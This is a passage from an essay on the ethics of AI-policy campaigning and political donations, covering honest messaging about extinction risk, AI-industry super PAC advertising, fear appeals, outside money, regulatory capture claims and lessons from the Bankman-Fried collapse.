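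Fiefia leads a national group of state legislators on AI with Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he wants Congress to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and states to keep their powers over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He also opposes a proposed three-year limit on state AI laws, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He plans to reintroduce his bill next session. If Utah's Republican legislature passes it over the White House's objections, that will be better evidence that Republican officials can still support AI safety than any poll.

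## The ethics of campaigning and giving

A campaigner who gives conservatives one reason for a law and liberals another can seem willing to say whatever works. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who invests in AI companies, makes this accusation in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026). He says he disagrees with people who honestly fear extinction but respects them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whichever message will turn people against AI. Nate Soares, who does fear extinction, objects to much the same practice.

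### Talking about jobs while fearing extinction

Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, argues that people notice when speakers don't give their real reasons, and then stop trusting them. He adds that officials take frank talk about superintelligence better than campaigners expect, that laws on deepfakes would not stop anyone from building it, and that there may be too little time to introduce the public to the subject in stages. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published by MIRI, the research institute where Soares is president, says that listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment, and that campaigners' fear is easier to dismiss if they seem ashamed of it.

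People are worse at spotting dishonesty than Soares suggests. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined some 200 studies in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. But campaigners leave written evidence. Ng knew about the message testing because a British group had published the results. A movement that discusses its strategy on public forums should expect its audience to find out about it.

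There is also an honest case for starting with jobs or children. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that a parent who first worries about chatbots may go on to ask why developers can't make these systems reliably safe, and so come to understand the larger problem. On this view the first subject introduces the larger problem, so the argument works only if the campaign goes on to discuss it.

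Philosophers disagree about which of these practices count as manipulation. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) reviews several definitions, including one by which people manipulate when they hide their intentions, even if everything they say is true. That definition would condemn many coalitions, since a union and a safety group may want the same audit law for different reasons. It seems fairer to separate a campaigner's aim from the motive behind it. Someone who openly asks for an audit law has not misled anyone about their aim, even if their leaflet doesn't list every reason for it.

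The political theorist Keith Dowding offers a stricter standard, which Noggle also describes. Persuaders should offer only reasons they accept themselves, and should care more about finding the truth or reaching agreement than about winning. Dowding meant that meeting both conditions guarantees honest persuasion, so breaking one doesn't prove manipulation. Hardly any political advertisement meets the second condition, but the first is more useful. A campaigner who thinks data centres use little water breaks it by complaining about their water use because voters dislike waste.

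Some campaigners reply that every message has to put something first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) answers a similar defence with the example of a man on a crowded train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to push a rival for a job out of the door. A selection of true statements can also mislead. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, accept that residents' complaints are legitimate, but worry that the focus on data centers hides the growing wealth and political influence of AI companies.

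Before printing a leaflet about power bills, a campaigner could check four things:

- whether the campaigner believes the claim about bills, including its size
- whether the proposed law would do anything about bills
- whether staff would tell a reader who asked that they worry more about extinction
- whether readers would feel tricked if they saw the strategy memo.

A leaflet about high bills that calls for tests on dangerous models fails the second question, because the tests would not lower anyone's bill. A leaflet about chatbots and suicide that calls for the same tests could pass, if the tests would cover that harm.

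### Advertisements that never mention AI

Koltai (2026), writing for the investigative outlet Bellingcat, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Leading the Future funded one advertisement that praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", and another that called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees likewise supported a Republican and a Democrat in Texas with opposite messages about Trump. None of these four advertisements mentioned AI.

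Craig Murphy, a Republican consultant in Texas, defended the practice in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). He said the group was trying to help a campaign instead of talking about its own issue all the time. Voters may well care more about immigration than AI, and a true statement about immigration is still useful to them. But a network can't believe that opposing Trump's movement and fighting for it are both reasons to elect someone, so both networks fail Dowding's first condition.

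The attack on Alex Bores over the work his former employer, Palantir, did for ICE was worse. Wright, reporting for CNN, quotes the narrator as saying "ICE is powered by Bores' tech". Bores says he left Palantir because of that work. The group behind the attack had taken money from a Palantir founder, and it was asking voters who disliked Palantir's work for ICE to vote against Bores.

Disclosure is the usual remedy, and both networks have weakened it. Public First Action does not have to name its donors. The Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission that two of Leading the Future's super PACs had hidden who received their money. *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports the group's allegation that over 90% of the two PACs' spending went through new Delaware companies with no public presence. The allegations are unproven,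 but either way, viewers can learn little from a committee name like Think Big or Jobs and Democracy.

A fund can test an advertisement by imagining an added line on the screen, such as "Paid for by AI investors who want to override state AI laws" or "Paid for by people who want stricter AI laws". If the advertisement would fail with that line, it depends on viewers not knowing who paid. *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2015) suggests that such disclosure matters, since its experiment found that attacks by unknown groups worked better than attacks by candidates, but that naming the donors reduced the advantage. The industry can argue its case openly. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes Build American AI's plan to advertise its preferred laws directly.

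### When fear informs and when it exploits

Frightening people is not always manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of graphic smoking warnings, which may contain no new facts but still help people see a danger they had ignored. It also lists as manipulative the tactic of focusing someone's attention on something they fear and heightening that fear to change their mind. The difference seems to be whether the resulting fear fits the danger.

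Dowding asks persuaders to arouse only emotions that they feel themselves, and for the same reasons. A campaigner who sincerely fears extinction meets this standard even if they have badly overestimated the danger and leave their audience more afraid than the facts justify. Campaigners therefore also need to check their fear against other people's estimates of the risk.

Estimates of AI risk are easy to misuse. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer for the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. A campaigner could truthfully write that up to half of researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of such a catastrophe, while an opponent could truthfully write that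 the typical researcher puts it at 5%. Both claims omit that most of the researchers invited did not reply, and that knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects. An honest campaigner would give the range of estimates and say that nobody knows how likely such a catastrophe is.

PauseAI's *Communication strategy* tells members to show their worry and anger, but also to stress uncertainty and avoid saying that AI will take over. Soares and his co-author called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is honest because they believe it, but someone who reads only the title will not learn that most experts are less sure.

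Ng's best argument is that false alarms also kill people. He says that oil companies spread fear of nuclear power, and that the resulting air pollution caused millions of early deaths. Accidents and high costs also held nuclear power back, so he probably gives propaganda too much of the blame. But using less nuclear power did lead to more deaths from air pollution. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million such deaths. If a frightened public stopped AI systems that would have found new medicines, people who might have lived would die. A campaign for narrow rules on the most capable models is less likely to cause such deaths than a campaign for a general halt.

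Fear also harms the people who feel it. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis of 127 papers by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, found that frightening messages changed attitudes and behaviour, and worked better when they told people what they could do. PauseAI wants individuals to feel responsible because "there are no adults in the room". That may recruit activists, but someone who feels responsible for human survival and has only a petition to sign may just become distressed. A considerate organiser gives people a limited task and makes it acceptable to stop.

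A few people who hear warnings about AI may conclude that violence is justified. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to stay inside its San Francisco offices after a threat that it linked to someone formerly involved with the protest group Stop AI, according to WIRED. Critics of AI safety campaigns say such threats follow from telling people that a company may kill everyone. But anyone who warns truthfully about a grave danger runs this risk, and silence would leave everyone else uninformed. Campaigners can reduce the risk by condemning violence before anyone asks, avoiding language that treats named staff as murderers, and explaining that an attack on one company would not stop the others. The same standard applies to Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which calls deaths that a suppressed AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

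### Money from outside the district

Al Olszewski lost a Republican congressional primary in Montana by 30 points after a super PAC that Greg Brockman helped fund spent $877,000 on advertisements for his opponent. "I got crushed," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Given the margin, he would probably have lost without the advertisements, but his complaint still has force because people with no vote in Montana had far more influence on the race than most Montanans.

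Thomas Christiano, a philosopher of democracy, describes four ways in which money becomes political power in *Money in Politics* (2012). People with money can buy officials' votes, decide who can afford to run, shape what voters and legislators hear, and threaten to move their money elsewhere if they dislike the laws. The AI networks use the second and third methods, and AI companies can use the fourth when they choose where to build data centres. Christiano thinks citizens should have an equal chance to influence decisions, so all four trouble him even when the donor is right.

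In *Political Equality* (1989), Charles Beitz argues that political arrangements are fair if no one could reasonably refuse to accept them, which does not require equal influence. He gives weight to people's interests in being recognized as equals, in having their needs treated fairly, and in well-informed public debate. By this standard, outside money can improve an election if it lets voters hear a case that local donors ignore. An advertisement that hides its funder's cause is harder to defend on these grounds, because it adds nothing to the debate about AI.

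American law protects campaign spending from limits. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld limits on gifts to candidates, because large gifts can corrupt them, but struck down limits on spending. It reasoned that speech on a large scale costs money, and that limiting some people's speech to strengthen other people's is "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". *Citizens United* (2010) gave companies and unions the same right to spend independently of candidates, and a lower court soon allowed the unlimited gifts that fund super PACs. Defenders of unlimited spending add that voters can reject what they hear, and that politicians would set spending limits to protect themselves.

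These arguments are about what the government may forbid, so they don't show that a rich person ought to use the freedom to spend. The court in *Citizens United* also upheld disclosure rules by eight votes to one, because knowing who is speaking helps voters judge the message. Donors who cite the case to defend anonymous spending leave out this part of the ruling.

Outside donors can argue that Congress makes laws for the whole country, so a researcher in Ohio has a stake in who represents Manhattan. But that researcher already votes for a representative and two senators, and if having a stake entitled people to spend in other districts, the richest would have a say in all of them. This objection is stronger against larger donors. Each of the Brockmans gave Leading the Future $12.5 million, about 3,600 times the $3,500 that a supporter could give Bores for the primary. Most people can't spare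 $3,500 either, so the objection also applies to the smaller donors, though less strongly.

Donors can test a donation by stating the rule behind it and applying that rule to an opponent. Many AI safety donors follow a rule such as "spend what the law allows, wherever lives depend on it". Andreessen argues in his manifesto that lives depend on faster AI, so the same rule permits his spending. A safety donor who objects to the size of Andreessen's spending, and not only to its aim, should accept some limit on their own.

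Giving to charities rather than election campaigns still raises concerns about donors' power. In *Just Giving* (2018), Rob Reich writes that large foundations answer to neither voters nor customers, while tax deductions make the public pay for part of the donors' choices. He still defends foundations that take long-term risks which companies and elected governments avoid. Research on controlling advanced AI fits that defence better than advertising for a bill does. Emma Saunders-Hastings argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that donors can wrong people even when their projects succeed, by making others depend on their goodwill. AI safety groups that rely on a few funders are already in this position. If Anthropic's founders keep their pledge to give away 80% of their wealth, groups that campaign for AI rules may also come to depend on the share price of a company those rules cover.

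### Companies that pay for rules

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pigman, 2026, *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*). Regulatory capture means getting the government to write rules in a company's favour. Ng makes a related charge, that big AI companies call AI dangerous in order to block free open-source models that compete with theirs. Anthropic said it donated because vast resources had gone to groups that oppose safeguards. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic also wanted rules in its own favour.

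Regulation can help the companies it binds if it hurts their competitors more. If complying with a law costs every company $10 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $20 billion and 20% for one with $50 million. The large company may welcome the law because it ruins the small one. California's SB 53 largely avoids this problem because its main duties begin at $500 million in revenue, where the same cost would be at most 2%. Anthropic's support for the law therefore looks less like an attack on small rivals than Sacks suggests.己The charge that Anthropic backs rules to hurt competitors is more plausible for limits on chip exports, which it also supports and which hold back its Chinese rivals.

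A mixed motive doesn't make a rule bad. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that both Baptists and bootleggers supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans increased their own sales. Whether a ban was wise didn't depend on who funded the campaign for it. Voters still need to know about the bootleggers, because bootleggers may influence the details of the law.

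| Funder | What the funder could gain | What voters can see |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Fewer rules for the many AI companies their firm part-owns, including OpenAI | Gifts to the super PAC, but not any to its non-profit |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Fewer rules for OpenAI, where he is president | Gifts to the super PAC, but not any to its non-profit |
| Anthropic | Rivals would have to do what it already does, and its reputation for safety helps it sell to businesses | The gifts it has announced |
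| Dario Amodei and Anthropic's staff | Shares that rise if Anthropic does well | Gifts to super PACs and candidates, but not any to non-profits |

The best evidence that a funder is not acting out of self-interest is its support for a rule that would cost it more than its competitors. For Anthropic, that could be a rule letting outside auditors delay its releases. For Leading the Future's backers, it could be a federal law as strict as the state laws they want to override. A legislator offered help by either side can ask the funder which provision it supports that would lose it money.

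### Backing a candidate for one reason

In February 2026, Public First Action ran advertisements in Tennessee supporting two bills by Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). One was about children's online safety. The other would write into law the national framework that President Trump had called for in his order against state AI laws. An affiliated super PAC supported Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who wants to keep advanced chips from foreign adversaries. Many people who fear AI disagree with both senators about abortion, health care or Trump.

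The case for helping them anyway is that extinction would be worse than anything else a politician might do. Suppose electing one candidate would cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, that would save 80,000 lives on average. The rival's health policy would almost certainly save 2,000. On average, then, electing the first candidate would save 40 times as many lives.

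But the donor may be wrong about which candidate's AI policy is safer. The advantage shrinks quickly if the first candidate's policy might raise the risk by the same amount:

| Chance that the policy lowers risk | Chance that it raises risk | Average lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 80,000 |
| 55% | 45% | 8,000 |
| 51% | 49% | 1,600 |

If a donor is only 51% sure that the candidate's AI laws would help, the rival's health policy is worth more. A donor should therefore be fairly confident that the laws would help before accepting a clear harm in exchange. A long record on AI can justify that confidence better than one bill on chips or children.

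Donors can also be unsure which moral theory is right. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose weighing moral theories by how likely they are to be right, much as people weigh uncertain facts. They acknowledge that a theory on which the stakes are enormous can then outweigh all the others, even if it is probably wrong. Toby Newberry and Ord later suggested imagining the theories as delegates who bargain with each other in a parliament. A delegate who cares about the distant future might win most decisions about AI donations, but would have to concede something to those who care about rights. One concession would be for the donor to list, before meeting any candidates, the acts that would rule a candidate out, such as trying to overturn an election.

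The conflict is smaller in a safe-seat primary, where the candidates usually agree on most other subjects, than in a close general election. People who give to a network let its staff make these choices, so a Democrat who gives to Public First because of AI may pay for an advertisement that praises a candidate's loyalty to Trump. Networks should tell donors whether they can direct their money to one party's committee.

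### What organisers owe donors

When Eric Neyman urged readers to give to Bores on launch day, he apologised for making a big and unfair request of people who had just heard of the candidate. He told anyone who could not check the argument in time to wait, though he estimated that this would reduce the gift's effect by about 20%. That is a good standard for urgent appeals, because it tells donors how much delay matters and lets them decide. Organisers could go further by circulating the method and its assumptions weeks earlier, without the candidate's name, so that critics have time to find mistakes.

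Campaigns become less careful as a vote approaches. After Carrick Flynn lost in 2022, one of his supporters wrote that some late arguments for helping him had seemed to come more from loyalty than from careful reasoning. When friends and colleagues have given the maximum, refusing to give can feel like betrayal. Federal law forbids a company to threaten employees' jobs to make them donate, but doesn't cover a senior researcher who asks junior colleagues for donations at dinner. Decent organisers never ask people whose careers they influence to donate, and don't keep a public list of who gave.

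Donation records are public, permanent and easy to search. They show a donor's name, employer and occupation. ActBlue, the platform most Democrats use to raise money, reports even tiny gifts, so staying under the usual $200 limit may not keep a donor's name private. Neyman believed that the Trump administration was holding donations against some job applicants, and he tried to estimate the cost:

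- He put the chance of a future administration that discriminates against donors at 50%.
- Under such an administration, a gift would cost a technical researcher a job 20% of the time and a policy researcher 40% of the time.
- The combined chance is 10% for technical researchers and 20% for policy researchers.

He multiplied the chance that a researcher would seek a government job by the good they would do there as a share of the good Bores would do in Congress. He concluded that technical researchers should give $7,000 if the result was below 2%, and policy researchers if it was below 1%. For example, a policy researcher with a 20% chance of seeking such a job, who would do 2% as much good as Bores, scores 0.4% and should give by this rule.

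That answer assumes that the donor will later support other candidates like Bores, which is why Neyman tripled the benefit. For someone who gives only once, the limits fall to about 0.7% and 0.35%, and the same policy researcher should not donate. Neyman was also estimating the downsides of a donation he wanted people to make. However, he advised AI safety workers with no record of giving to Democrats against small donations of around $250, because the harm to their careers would outweigh the benefit.

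Foreign nationals who are not permanent residents may not donate to or spend money on any American election, federal or local, or help decide how a super PAC spends its money. They can volunteer. Permanent residents may give, but Neyman guessed that a gift to Democrats carried a 1% to 2% chance of preventing them from becoming citizens, which is a serious risk for raising a candidate's chance of winning by 0.08 percentage points. People who personally hold federal contracts, as some AI consultants do, may not give to federal candidates or super PACs.

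Giving in someone else's name, known as a straw donation, is also a crime. A researcher who has reached the legal limit can't give a friend $3,500 to donate, and a manager can't repay a colleague's gift through a bonus. In a community with many foreign researchers and wealthy employees, organisers should explain both rules in every appeal.

### The damage from Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was among the largest political donors of 2022 and the best-known funder of effective altruism. He publicly gave about $40 million, mostly to Democrats, and later said he had secretly given about as much to Republicans. FTX collapsed that November. Prosecutors said he had stolen customers' deposits and spent more than $100 million of them on political contributions, many in the names of two colleagues, who both pleaded guilty to campaign finance offences.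 A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Prosecutors had dropped the campaign finance charge against him because the Bahamas had not agreed to extradite him for it.

Bankman-Fried's downfall also hurt the causes he supported. His brother resigned from Guarding Against Pandemics, which had used Bankman-Fried's money to lobby for pandemic funding. Charities lost grants they had planned around, and FTX's bankruptcy managers asked politicians and non-profits to return what they had received. In 2023 the managers sought records of $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety. Some of the harm to the movement's reputation came before the fraud was known. The Democratic organiser who had criticised Flynn's campaign also accused Bankman-Fried's super PAC of running plainly false advertisements once Flynn began to fall behind.

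The people who took Sam Bankman-Fried's money could see how much they depended on him, even though they could not have seen the fraud in FTX's accounts. An organisation can test for this kind of dependence by asking what would happen if its largest donor were arrested next month. If it would have to close or spend a year explaining itself, it should find other donors, keep enough in reserve to repay recent gifts, and refuse money given under someone else's name. The Public First and Leading the Future networks would both fail this test. By September 2026, half the money Public First had raised came from Anthropic, and Leading the Future depended on the Brockmans, one investment firm and that firm's two founders.
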